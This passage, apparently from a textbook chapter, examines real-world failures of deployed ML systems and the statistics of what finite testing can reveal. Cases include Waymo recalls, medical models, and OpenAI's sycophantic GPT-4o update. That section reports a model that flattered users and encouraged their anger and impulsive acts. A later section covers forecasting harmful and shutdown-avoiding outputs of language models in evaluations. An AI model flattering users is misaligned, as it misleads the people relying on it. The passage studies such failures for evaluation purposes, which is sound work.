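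1. The cars already had a feature that stopped them from getting in the way of priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses.
2. A software release of 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do.
3. With the new predictions, the software sometimes judged that a car waiting for a school bus was blocking it.
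4. The car then drove on to get out of the way, although the bus still had its lights flashing or its stop arm out.

The feature had not caused this behaviour before the August release, so testing that feature alone would probably have missed the problem. Waymo did not say in the report which tests the release had passed.

Waymo's monitoring detected the first known case on 22 September, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a bus and then carried on. NHTSA learned of the problem from a media report about a Waymo in Georgia and opened an investigation on 17 October. According to NHTSA's *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), that car came out of a side street and drove around the front of a stopped bus, close to children getting off.

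Waymo's engineers found the cause in October while looking into a rise in such events, and the company updated every affected car between 5 and 17 November. In December it filed a recall covering 3,067 vehicles, which formally recorded the defect and the software update. It knew of 12 traffic citations linked to the behaviour and no collisions.

This record doesn't show that a learned model was at fault. Driving companies commonly use learned models to predict what other road users will do, but Waymo did not say whether its new prediction method was learned, or whether it predicted less accurately than the old one. The remedy Waymo described was to make the car prioritize staying stopped for a school bus over getting out of the way, so the mistake may have been in a rule that engineers wrote by hand.

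### Incidents after the school-bus update

Waymo said it believed the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). But the Austin school district had documented 19 violations by late November and reported five incidents from that month. Some of the cars involved might not have received the update yet, but that can't explain all the cases, because Austin officials pointed to at least three after 17 November, according to The Washington Times (2025).

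One later case had a different cause, at least in part. *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary account by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes a Waymo in Austin that was the first vehicle to stop for an oncoming school bus on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

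The car referred a doubtful case to a person, who judged it incorrectly. The investigators have not yet determined the probable cause.

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query into 2,895 Waymo vehicles to assess whether the update was adequate. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the regulator acted because most of the incidents it had identified came after Waymo said the update was complete. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements around school buses and had "received no citations since March".

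Most of the incidents came after the update, which shows that the problem continued, but the update may still have reduced their frequency. The faulty release was in wide use for about two months, while the query came almost a year after the update. If there were 20 incidents in those two months and 30 in the following twelve, 60% would have come after the update, even though the monthly average had dropped from 10 to 2.5.

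Calculating a failure rate requires knowing how often the cars met stopped school buses. In December 2025, NHTSA asked Waymo for that number for each car, but the answer isn't public. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) notes that the regulator also marked the total number of incidents as confidential. The Austin figures differ too, with the district counting 19 violations and NHTSA's summary listing eight citations.

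### Closed freeways and police officers

Waymo issued three more recalls in 2026 for situations in which the usual rules of a road had temporarily changed.

| Recall | Vehicles | What the cars did | Known events | Remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2025 | 3,067 | Drove on past stopped school buses | 12 citations, no collisions | Update completed in November 2025 |
| June 2026 | 3,871 | Entered freeway construction zones | 13 entries in April and May | Update completed in June |
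| November 2026 | 4,488 | Drove in closed freeway lanes | 11 incidents in October and November, no collisions | Still in development |
| November 2026 | 4,488 | Did not stay stopped for police hand signals | One collision | Update completed on 6 November |

The June recall began with six cars in Phoenix that drove past ramp-closure signs and into planned construction zones. Waymo restricted freeway driving while it changed its operations. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area then drove between the cones marking a closed lane.

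In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026), Waymo says the cars may have failed to recognise the construction zone, given too much weight to avoiding other hazards on the freeway, or both. Failing to recognise the zone would be much like the errors on ImageNet-A. Giving too much weight to other hazards would be a planning mistake that could happen even if the car had recognised every cone. Waymo says the cars in Phoenix did not recognise the closure signs. For the Bay Area, it gives both causes without saying how many cars each affected.

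The update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones and to slow the car when it might be in one. Freeway rides resumed on 25 June. *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* (Rivers, 2026) reports eight more incidents in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, followed by three on 9 November. California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from the state's freeways from 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". Waymo then suspended freeway driving in its other cities.

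The construction-zone incidents came in clusters, with five cars on one day in Phoenix and seven on one day in the Bay Area. Every car runs much the same software, so a closure that one car handles badly is likely to cause trouble for others. The 13 entries may therefore represent only a few distinct situations. This makes the failures easier to reproduce and repair, but one unfamiliar road layout can also affect many cars before anyone intervenes.

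In another incident, a Waymo tried to pass a traffic break, in which police cars with flashing lights weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back. Hogan, in *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis Because They're Not Great At Dealing With Human Instructions*, recalls being confused by a first traffic break but still slowing down and staying behind the police. The Waymo incident is close to a natural adversarial example in real use, but the public accounts don't establish whether the software failed to recognise the police cars or recognised them and tried to pass anyway.

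The hand-signal recall followed a collision at an intersection. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the car had followed an officer's directions, but something then temporarily blocked its view of the officer. A human driver would probably remember that the officer was still there. It is unclear whether the car's failure came from a learned model, from how the software stores past observations, or from a rule about when to proceed.

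### A low crash rate with a failing slice

Waymo's overall safety record looks very good. When it announced the school-bus recall, the company said its cars had twelve times fewer injury crashes involving pedestrians than human drivers (Bloomberg Government, *Waymo Plans Software Recall to Address Bus Incidents*, 2025). By September 2026, it was reporting 95% fewer serious crashes.

The earlier claim matches a 2025 study by Kusano and colleagues, most of them Waymo employees, which covered 56.7 million driverless miles. They found 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians and 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than a benchmark for human drivers in the same cities. The comparison was for city streets, and Waymo opened freeway rides to the public only in November 2025, so the study provides no evidence about freeway construction zones.

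Even a crash rate that covers every kind of road can hide a dangerous slice, just as overall accuracy hid the dark photographs in the earlier example. Suppose that the cars have one injury crash per million miles, that one mile in 10,000 involves a stopped school bus, and that the risk on those miles is 100 times as high:

overall rate = (0.9999 × 1) + (0.0001 × 100) = 1.01 crashes per million miles

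If the risk of an injury crash around school buses rose a hundredfold, the overall injury crash rate would rise by just 1%. A fleet that had 80% fewer injury crashes than human drivers before the increase would still have about 80% fewer after it.

These numbers are invented, and the record contains no evidence that Waymo's cars are that dangerous near school buses. Most of the incidents behind the recalls would not appear in a crash rate because they involved no crash. NHTSA and the NTSB are separately investigating a January 2026 collision in which a Waymo struck a child near a school in Santa Monica, but neither has linked it to the school-bus defect.

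The good average performance of Waymo's cars and their failures around school buses both matter. Replacing human drivers with these cars could prevent many injuries even if the cars handle school buses worse than people do. It is unknown whether they do. Waymo's safety board looked at how often people illegally pass school buses before deciding on the recall, but the company did not publish a comparison in its report.

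### A pneumonia detector that recognised hospitals

In medicine, researchers can often check a model's answers against patient records. In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia in chest radiographs*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) used 158,323 chest X-rays from the US National Institutes of Health, Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and Indiana University's hospital network. They tested what would happen if a hospital adopted a detector developed elsewhere, though they never put their model into clinical use.

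The scores are again AUCs, here for ranking X-rays with pneumonia above those without it.

| Training data | New X-rays from the same source | X-rays from Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai and NIH | 0.931 | 0.815 |

In three of the team's five comparisons between familiar and unfamiliar hospitals, the score was clearly lower at the unfamiliar one. For the two single-source models, the drop at Indiana was small enough to be due to chance.

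The model trained on both sources had the best score at home and also the largest drop. Much of its apparent skill could have come from recognising the hospital. Pneumonia appeared in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays but only 1.2% of NIH's. About 92% of the pneumonia cases in the combined collection therefore came from Mount Sinai, compared with only 20% of the other X-rays. A "detector" that gave every Mount Sinai X-ray a high score and every NIH X-ray a low one would get

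AUC = (0.92 × 0.80) + ½ × [(0.92 × 0.20) + (0.08 × 0.80)] = 0.86

The first term covers pairs that the model ranks correctly, and the second gives half credit for ties. The model would outperform both single-source models without detecting pneumonia.

There is strong evidence that this model relied on a shortcut, the hospital where the X-ray was taken. Zech and colleagues trained a network to identify the hospital from the X-ray, and it was right more than 99.9% of the time, so the cue was easy to learn. They also strengthened the cue by making pneumonia ten times as common at one hospital as at the other. The model's score then rose on the hospitals it was trained on but not at Indiana, as one would expect if it was using the hospital as a cue.

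### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and early treatment matters. Epic, a large supplier of hospital record systems, offered its customers a model that estimates each patient's risk of sepsis from their records. The model was a logistic regression fitted to about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of US hospitals used it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83 to its customers, but independent researchers had published little about how well the model worked.

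Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested it on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold in Epic's recommended range, the results were:

- Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, about 7% of the total.
- The model raised an alert in 6,971 stays, or 18%.
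- It caught 843 of the sepsis cases (33%) and missed 1,709.
- Only 12% of the alerts were for patients who developed sepsis, so staff would have had to assess about eight patients to find one.

The model also found few cases that doctors were missing. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, about 7% of all the sepsis patients.

Wong and colleagues defined sepsis differently from Epic, which may explain part of the gap between their AUC of 0.63 and Epic's figures, so the gap isn't a clean measure of distribution shift. Epic objected that the study did not allow for hospitals tuning the model before they switch it on. Moving the alert threshold would change the alert counts above, but not the AUC.

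Later work suggests the model uses a shortcut. In 2024 Kamran and colleagues, also at Michigan, tested the model using only the data available by certain points in a patient's stay. The AUC was 0.87 over the whole stay, 0.62 before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and 0.53 before a doctor ordered a blood culture, a test for infection. When a doctor suspects sepsis, the orders for tests and treatment become part of the patient's data, so a model that relies on them may look accurate while mostly detecting cases the doctor already suspects.

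Sepsis models from other developers have similar problems. *A methodological systematic review of validation and performance of sepsis real-time prediction models* (2025) covers 91 studies. The median AUC was 0.886 when researchers tested models on data from six hours before sepsis began, and 0.783 when they used data from outside hospitals and counted every prediction during a patient's stay. These medians come from different groups of studies and the scoring also changed, so the drop isn't due to new hospitals alone.

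The review also reports a utility score that rewards timely alerts and penalises late, missed and false ones. The median score was 0.381 in tests at the original hospitals but −0.164 at outside hospitals, which is worse than the zero a model would score if it never raised an alert.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina, and screening can find the damage before a person loses sight. Google developed a model that detects this damage in photographs of the eye. In 2019, Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues tested it on stored photographs of more than 7,000 Thai patients. The model found 97% of the cases that needed a specialist and correctly cleared 96% of the other patients, while human graders found 74% and cleared 98%. But the test used only photographs that were good enough to grade.

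Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020) then studied the system in 11 Thai clinics for *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics for the Detection of Diabetic Retinopathy*. They watched nurses use it and interviewed them. In the first six months the nurses submitted 1,838 photographs, and the system rejected 393 (21%) as too poor to grade.

Many of the causes were practical. Pupils open wider in the dark, which gives a better photograph, but only two of the clinics had a screening room that staff could darken. The system also rejected some photographs with a little blur or a dark patch, although nurses believed they could see enough to judge them. Under the study's rules, a patient whose photograph was rejected had to see a specialist, which could mean a long trip and a day off work. Slow internet connections caused further delays. At one clinic the connection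 failed for two hours, and the nurses screened 100 patients instead of the expected 200.

The model rejected images unlike the clear photographs it was trained on, which is usually the desired behavior under distribution shift. None of this shows that it misdiagnosed anyone. But the stored collection contained no ungradable photographs, so accuracy measured on it could not be used to predict how often the system would reject images or how that would burden patients.

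The system's diagnoses were mostly accurate in a larger study of its use in Thailand's national screening programme, which Ruamviboonsuk and colleagues published in 2022. Among 7,651 patients, the system detected 91.4% of those with sight-threatening disease and correctly cleared 95.4% of the others. The main problem in the clinics was therefore image quality and how the system fitted into the nurses' work, which a better classifier would not have solved.

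### The GPT-4o update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered people, agreed with their doubts, encouraged their anger and urged them to act on impulse. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time.

OpenAI explained what had happened in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Before release, the update had gone through several kinds of test:

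- In offline evaluations, which run a model on stored prompts, it did well on subjects such as mathematics and coding, as well as on general helpfulness.
- Staff checked it for dangerous answers and for serious risks such as help with weapons.
- In a trial with a small share of ChatGPT's users, people seemed to like it.
- Experts talked to it at length. Some of them thought that its behaviour felt slightly off.

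OpenAI's written principles for the model discouraged sycophancy, but its release checks did not test for it. Testers were uneasy about the update, but it scored well and users liked it, so the company released it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision.

By Sunday 27 April, users' complaints and the company's own monitoring had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's system prompt that night as a stopgap. The next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

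The learned model was clearly at fault here, since going back to the older version removed the behaviour. It is less certain what in training caused it. OpenAI's early assessment was that several changes that had each looked beneficial alone may have combined to produce it. One was a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. People often prefer agreement, so this reward may have weakened the main training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

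The user trial had the same weakness. It used real people with real questions, so there was no distribution shift, but it measured whether people liked the answers, and flattery would raise that score. A larger trial might only have made the company more confident. OpenAI did say that use had shifted, with many more people asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice than a year before. Agreeing with the user can do more harm in those conversations than in requests for help with code.

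OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and would let problems such as deception, unreliability or a bad personality block a release, even when the scores looked good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing and to let volunteers try some updates before release. It seems to have followed through at least on measuring sycophancy. In the GPT-5 system card, published that August, OpenAI reported sycophancy results from offline tests and a preliminary estimate that sycophantic replies to free users had fallen by 69% compared with the latest GPT-4o.

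### Failures that leave no record

The number of failures recorded depends heavily on how they are monitored. The Austin bus that the Waymo passed in January had cameras that record drivers who ignore the stop arm. A district without such cameras might report almost no violations, however the cars behaved. We therefore can't tell from Austin's 19 violations and Atlanta's six in which city the cars did worse.

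Other failures look like ordinary bad luck. When a sepsis model gives no alert for a patient who later becomes very ill, the doctors see only that the patient became ill, which often happens where no model is used. Researchers found the misses at Michigan only by comparing the model's scores with the outcomes of tens of thousands of hospital stays. Many hospitals that bought the same model had no team to do this. Methods of monitoring for such failures exist, but they all require someone to establish the right answer for at least some cases.

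The companies also control much of the evidence about causes. Waymo wrote the recall reports on its cars, and OpenAI wrote the account of its update. Both had reasons to be accurate, and Waymo has a legal duty to report safety defects, but outsiders can't rerun either company's tests. The school-bus report describes a plausible chain of events, but incidents continued after Waymo's repair, so there may have been other causes the company hadn't found.

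Public records also leave out many of the faults that testing catches, because companies usually fix them before release without telling the public. Outsiders therefore can't work out what share of faults testing misses. Waymo could at least make the recall query much easier to judge by publishing how many stopped school buses its cars met each month and how many they passed.

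## What a finite test can rule out: the statistics

Before release, a developer has test results but no counts from actual use, such as how many stopped school buses Waymo's cars meet. A good test result can mislead in two ways. The test may draw from the right distribution but have too few inputs to reveal rare failures. Or its inputs may come from the wrong distribution, in which case adding more of the same kind doesn't help. The developer can calculate the size of the first problem from the test alone, but calculating the second requires an assumption about how use will differ from the test.

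### No failures in n trials

Suppose that a model gets all n test inputs right. Its true failure rate p may still be above zero. If the inputs are independent draws, the chance of a clean test is (1 − p)ⁿ, which shrinks as p grows. The highest failure rate that would still produce a clean test 5% of the time is the solution of

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

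p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, the 95% upper bound on the failure rate after n trials without a failure is about 3/n. The bound is 1% after 300 clean trials and 0.03% after 10,000. A test of 10,000 inputs with no failures therefore can't rule out a failure rate of 0.03%, which would mean 30,000 failures in 100 million uses. A single failure in the test raises the bound only to about 4.7/n.

Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, applied the rule to published series of keyhole operations. None of the series reported a patient dying or losing a limb from an injury to a major blood vessel. The upper bounds on the risk still ranged from 0.4% to 12%, and the 12% bound corresponds to a series of only about 25 patients.

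The "95%" means that if the true failure rate were above 3/n, a test with no failures would happen less than 5% of the time. It is not the probability that the rate is below 3/n. Calculating that probability requires a prior, a statement of how likely each rate seemed before the test. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems* recommends using all the available information to choose the prior, because cautious upper bounds can distort later calculations. For example, if 100 components each pass 300 tests, each has an upper bound of 1%, and adding the bounds gives an unrealistic total failure rate of 100%.

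### A slice that never turns up

The same formula gives the chance that a test contains no example of a particular slice. For a slice that makes up 1 in 20,000 inputs and a test of 10,000:

(1 − 1/20,000)^10,000 ≈ e^(−0.5) ≈ 0.61

So there is a 61% chance that the test contains no examples from the slice and the developer learns nothing about it. There is a further 30% chance that the test contains exactly one. A failure on that example would lower the accuracy by a hundredth of a percentage point and look like an isolated mistake. In 100 million uses, a model that always fails on the slice would fail about 5,000 times.

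The slice in this example is as rare in use as in the test, whereas the share of dark photographs in the earlier example grew. A test can miss such a slice even without distribution shift.

The test would need about 60,000 random inputs to have a 95% chance of including at least one example from the slice. Measuring accuracy on the slice takes more than one example, and a random sample would need about two million inputs to supply 100. A developer who knows about the slice can collect 100 examples directly, often with little effort, so random samples this large are needed mainly for slices that nobody has thought of.

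### Miles and hours without failure

In *Driving to Safety*, Kalra and Paddock (2016) asked how far driverless cars would have to drive to prove that they are safe. In 2013, the United States had 1.09 traffic deaths per 100 million miles driven. By the rule of three, driverless cars would have to drive about 275 million miles (3 / 0.0000000109) without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher. A test fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

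That is the easiest case, because it assumes the cars cause no deaths. The table gives the miles needed for this case and for two harder goals.

| Goal | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Show that the rate is no higher than for human drivers, with no failures | 275 million | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
| Measure a rate like that of human drivers to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
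| Show that the rate is lower, if it is in fact 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

Smaller improvements are much harder to prove. If the cars caused 5% fewer deaths instead of 20% fewer, the last goal would take 215 billion miles. Large improvements in common events are easier to prove, which is why the 2025 study of Waymo could show a clear reduction in injury crashes with 56.7 million miles. That distance is about a fifth of the minimum for deaths, so even with no deaths, the true rate could be as high as about five times that of human drivers. Waymo's cars have driven much further since.

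These calculations also treat the fleet as one unchanging system. Miles driven before a software update count as evidence about the new version only if it is no worse than the old one, and Waymo's school-bus failures began with an update.

Engineers had reached similar conclusions about aircraft software more than 20 years earlier. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, Butler and Finelli (1993) considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour flight must be at most one in a billion. At that limit, the system would run for an average of ten billion hours, or over a million years, before failing. Even with 10,000 copies running at once, testers would wait an average of 114 years to see one failure.

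They also checked whether progress during debugging could shorten the testing. In one experiment, a program failed on 98% of inputs after the first repair and on less than 0.1% after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would meet the aircraft standard after 23 repairs, but finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years. Common bugs turn up first, so each later one takes longer to find and causes fewer failures.

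Butler and Finelli found an exception for systems that receive few inputs. Testing flight software takes so long because it handles about ten inputs a second, and each one is a chance to fail. A system that receives one input a day has far fewer chances, so it can meet the same standard with a higher failure rate per input. If each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls from over a million years to 1.3 years. Image classifiers and language models can benefit from this because a developer can run many test inputs at once, but it is difficult to obtain that many realistic inputs with correct answers.

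Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, approached the problem with a prior. For an observer who starts with no relevant knowledge, and a program that has run for t₀ hours without failing, they derive

chance of t more hours without failure = t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours of testing without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of running another 1,000 hours without one, and about a 0.1% chance of running a million. A 50% chance of a billion hours without failure therefore requires a billion hours of failure-free testing. A strong prior belief that the program is reliable would reduce the testing needed, but most of the confidence would then come from the prior. Littlewood and Strigini doubted that a record of good engineering practice could justify a strong enough prior.

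Another way around the limit would be to run two separately written programs and rely on them never failing together. If each fails on 1 in 100,000 inputs and the failures are unrelated, both fail on only 1 in 10 billion. Littlewood and Strigini object that some inputs are harder than others for everyone. Suppose that all the failures fall on the hardest thousandth of inputs, where each program independently fails 1% of the time. Both then fail on 1 in 10 million inputs, a thousand times as often as in the first calculation. ImageNet classifiers have a similar problem, since photographs that one classifier gets wrong tend to be ones that others get wrong too.

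Faster computers have since changed the practical limits. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), looking back at their earlier paper in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agreed that engineers could now simulate very long tests. The main doubts then concern the simulation and the program that checks each answer. They also rejected the common belief that they had set a fixed numerical limit on what testing can show, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence available for it.

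### Good-Turing estimation of unseen failures

The missing-slice calculation requires knowing how common the slice is. In practice, nobody knows how many kinds of rare failure a system has, or how rare they are. Alan Turing and I. J. Good found a way around this while breaking Enigma codes in the Second World War, as Böhme (2018) recounts in *STADS*. Their estimate uses the types that have turned up exactly once:

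chance that the next draw is of an unseen type ≈ s / n

where n is the number of draws and s is the number of types seen once.

Suppose testers run 1,000 sessions with a new program and 50 of them fail. Three common faults cause 42 of the failures, and eight other faults cause one each. Then s is 8, and the chance that the next session fails in a new way is about 8 / 1,000, or 0.8%. If the developers repair all 11 known faults perfectly, roughly 8,000 of the next million sessions will still fail, in ways that never appeared in the test.

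The estimate works because being seen once and not being seen at all are closely related. A type with frequency p turns up exactly once in n draws with probability n × p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹, so it adds this to s / n on average:

p × (1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹

It is absent with probability (1 − p)ⁿ, so it adds this to the average share of unseen types:

p × (1 − p)ⁿ

For rare types, the two are almost equal, whatever p is. Suppose there are 1,000 slices, each making up 1 in 20,000 inputs. A test of 10,000 inputs will miss about 607 of them, which together account for 3.03% of all inputs. About 303 will appear exactly once, and 303 / 10,000 is also 3.03%. The tester can therefore estimate the share of inputs in missed slices by counting the slices that appear once, without knowing how many slices there are.

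The first expression is always slightly larger, so on average the estimate is a little too high. *An Upper Bound on the Probability That a User Encounters an Undiscovered Defect* (Hernández-Suárez and Hernández-Cuevas, 2026) therefore recommends the estimate as a cautious upper bound for deciding whether to release software. But it is an upper bound only on average. In the paper's simulation of 25 reports of 20 equally common bugs, the estimate averaged 29.3% and the true value 27.7%, yet the estimate was too low in 47% of the runs. A developer who wants protection similar to that of the rule of three, whose bound fails at most 5% of the time, has to add a margin to the estimate.

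They also divide by the number of bug reports, which gives the chance that the next report concerns a new bug. In the example above, that chance is 8 / 50, or 16%, while a user starting a session has a 0.8% chance of meeting a new bug. The estimate also doesn't cover bugs hidden by a known bug. If the sign-in screen crashes for everyone, testers see one bug many times and s is zero, but fixing it lets users reach all the bugs behind it.

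All of this assumes that the draws are independent and come from the population that will use the system. If every tester ran each task twice, most faults would appear at least twice, and s would fall towards zero without the program improving. Böhme applied the method to fuzzers, programs that generate test inputs automatically. There it estimates the chance that the fuzzer's next input finds something new, but a user's inputs may be very different.

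Testers can also count kinds of program behaviour instead of kinds of failure. According to *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018), the estimate gives an upper bound on the chance that the next generated input exposes an error, even if none has appeared so far.

Machine-learning models raise a further difficulty, because their errors don't come sorted into types. A tester could count a misread bicycle in snow and a misread bicycle in fog as one type or as two. Finer categories produce more types seen only once, which raises the estimate. The estimate is meaningful only if the testers defined the failure types before counting.

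### Forecasting rare outputs of language models

A language model usually picks its words partly at random, so it can answer the same query well a thousand times and badly once. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) get more information from each test query than a single answer gives by measuring its elicitation probability, p, the chance that an answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. These probabilities differ even when every query passes an ordinary test, and the highest ones indicate how close the model came to failing.

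The forecast takes four steps:

1. Measure p for a few hundred or a thousand test queries.
2. Convert each p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which rises as p rises.
3. Fit a straight line through the ten highest scores, relating each score to the logarithm of how rare a score that high is.
4. Extend the line to the number of queries expected in use.

Extreme value theory, the statistics of the largest values in a sample, gives reasons to expect a straight line for many distributions, though not for all. With these scores, a straight line means that p moves closer to 1 by a fixed rule. If p is written as a power of ten, such as 10⁻⁶, the exponent shrinks by the same proportion each time the number of queries grows tenfold. In this invented example, that proportion is a third.

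| Number of queries | Exponent | Typical highest p | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | −6 | 1 in 1,000,000 | Measured |
| 1,000 | −4 | 1 in 10,000 | Measured |
| 10,000 | −2.7 | About 1 in 460 | Forecast |
| 100,000 | −1.8 | About 1 in 60 | Forecast |

In this case, a test of 1,000 queries with one answer each would almost certainly have missed the behaviour. But the forecast is that a much larger set will probably include a query that produces it about once in 60 tries.

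Jones and colleagues tested the method on four versions of Claude from 2024. They used between 100 and 1,000 harmful queries to forecast the highest p among 10,000 to 90,000 queries of the same kind. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. When they used 900 queries to forecast for 90,000, it was within that range 86% of the time.

The forecasts were off by an average of 1.7 powers of ten, or a factor of about 50. If that average covers the same forecasts as the 72%, the remaining 28% must have been off by a factor of more than 3,000 on average. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, which is the dangerous direction. A simpler method, which fits a bell curve to all the scores instead of a line to the highest ones, was too low 72% of the time.

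Forecasts of how often queries would exceed a fixed p were better, typically off by a factor of six or seven. The method also worked fairly well for multiple-choice questions about behaviour such as seeking power or avoiding shutdown, where forecasts of the highest p were off by 5 percentage points on average. The average error was 14 points when no test query had reached 50%, which is when a developer most needs a forecast.

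Most of the misuse forecasts used the probability of one specific answer or keyword, which takes little compute to calculate but leaves out other wordings of the same content. In a smaller experiment with sampled answers, the team was right in 75% of cases about whether the highest p would pass 50%.

The largest of these forecasts went about a thousandfold beyond the test. Forecasting from 1,000 queries to a billion would extend the line a millionfold, and nobody has checked whether it stays straight that far.

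Jones and colleagues also assume that the test queries and the queries in use come from the same distribution. They say that they did not study shifts between the two, and that people may adapt their queries to the model or start using it for new things. Their method therefore accounts for a model receiving many more queries in use than in testing, but not for it receiving different kinds of queries. A forecast based on last year's queries could be accurate for a billion more like them but badly wrong for the queries that a new product attracts.

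Measuring a very small p is expensive in itself. If a model gives a harmful answer once in 10,000 tries, 500 samples will contain none about 95% of the time. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, reduce the cost with importance sampling. They alter the model's internal activity so that it gives harmful answers more often, sample from the altered model, and then correct for the alteration:

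estimate = average over all samples of (h × chance of the answer in the original model / chance of the answer in the altered model)

where h is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other.

Suppose the altered model gives a harmful answer one time in ten, and each harmful answer is 1,000 times as likely under the altered model as under the original. About 50 of 500 samples from the altered model are then harmful, and each counts as 1/1,000. The estimated rate of harmful answers for the original model is 50 × 0.001 / 500, or 1 in 10,000. In tests on small open models, Angell and colleagues needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples to match the results of ordinary sampling.

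They also showed that testing only one answer per request can miss harmful behavior. Llama-3.1-8B complied with 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it gave only its most likely answer. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of the requests. For Olmo-3-7B, the share rose from 0.3% to 17.9%.

Another model judged the answers, and with so many samples even a very accurate judge can inflate these figures. A judge that wrongly flags 1 harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer for 63% of requests. The low result for Olmo suggests that this judge makes such errors less often, at least on Olmo's answers, but some of the 74% may still be false alarms.

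Rewording a request, without trying to trick the model, sometimes changed the chance of a harmful answer by several powers of ten. An accurate estimate for one wording is therefore a poor guide to another, and the same may be true of forecasts for different populations of queries.

### Inputs from the wrong distribution

In the rule of three, n counts only test cases drawn from the distribution that the claim is about. A developer who tests on ten million daytime photographs therefore learns no more about night-time ones than a developer who tests on ten thousand. Littlewood and Strigini made the same point about software in 1993. They noted that the same operating system could be much more reliable at one site than at another, and that engineers could not use results from one environment to predict reliability in another because they had no way to measure how demanding an environment was.

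In 2010 Ben-David and colleagues published the best-known attempt at such a conversion, in *A theory of learning from different domains*. For tasks with two possible labels, they proved that every model in a given class satisfies

error in use ≤ error at the source + ½d + λ

The source is the distribution behind the training and test data, and the class is the set of models that a training method could produce. The terms mean the following:

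- The error at the source is what an ordinary test measures, apart from chance.
- The divergence d compares the inputs and ignores the labels. Take any two models in the class and find how often they disagree at the source and how often they disagree in use. The largest gap between those two rates, over all pairs of models, is ½d.
- The last term, λ, describes how compatible the two tasks are. For each model in the class, add its error at the source to its error in use. The smallest such sum is λ, so it is low only if some single model does well in both places.

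In the earlier example of dark photographs, the model's error was 5% in the test, where 1% of the images were dark, and about 23% in use, where 20% were dark. If two models in the class disagree on exactly the dark images, they disagree on 1% of images in the test and 20% in use, so ½d is 19 points. No pair can have a larger gap, because only the share of dark images changed. If the class also contains a perfect model, λ is zero and the bound is 5 + 19 = 24%, close to the actual error of about 23%. If the best available model has an error of 5% in both places, λ is 10 points and the bound rises to 34%.

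A developer can estimate the first term from labelled test data, and d from unlabelled inputs collected in use. But estimating λ requires correct labels for those inputs, and a developer with enough of these labels could measure the error in use directly.

Swapping the names of cats and dogs, as in the earlier example, leaves the photographs unchanged, so d is zero. But every model's error rates before and after the swap add up to 100%, so λ is 100%.

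For large neural networks, the bound is often useless even when λ is small. Such networks can learn to separate almost any two collections of pictures, which makes d very large. The network that identified which hospital an X-ray came from was right more than 99.9% of the time. If the class contains that network and one that always gives the same answer, ½d is above 99 percentage points. The bound then allows the pneumonia detector to be wrong on nearly every X-ray at the new hospital. Yet detectors trained at one hospital lost only a few points of AUC at another, so a large divergence doesn't mean that the model will fail.

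### Why every guarantee needs an assumption

A better theorem could tighten the bound, but it would still need assumptions. Suppose all the labelled pictures of cats and dogs are light, but half the pictures seen in deployment are dark. Two worlds could then differ only in the correct labels for dark pictures, so that each dark cat in one world is a dog in the other.

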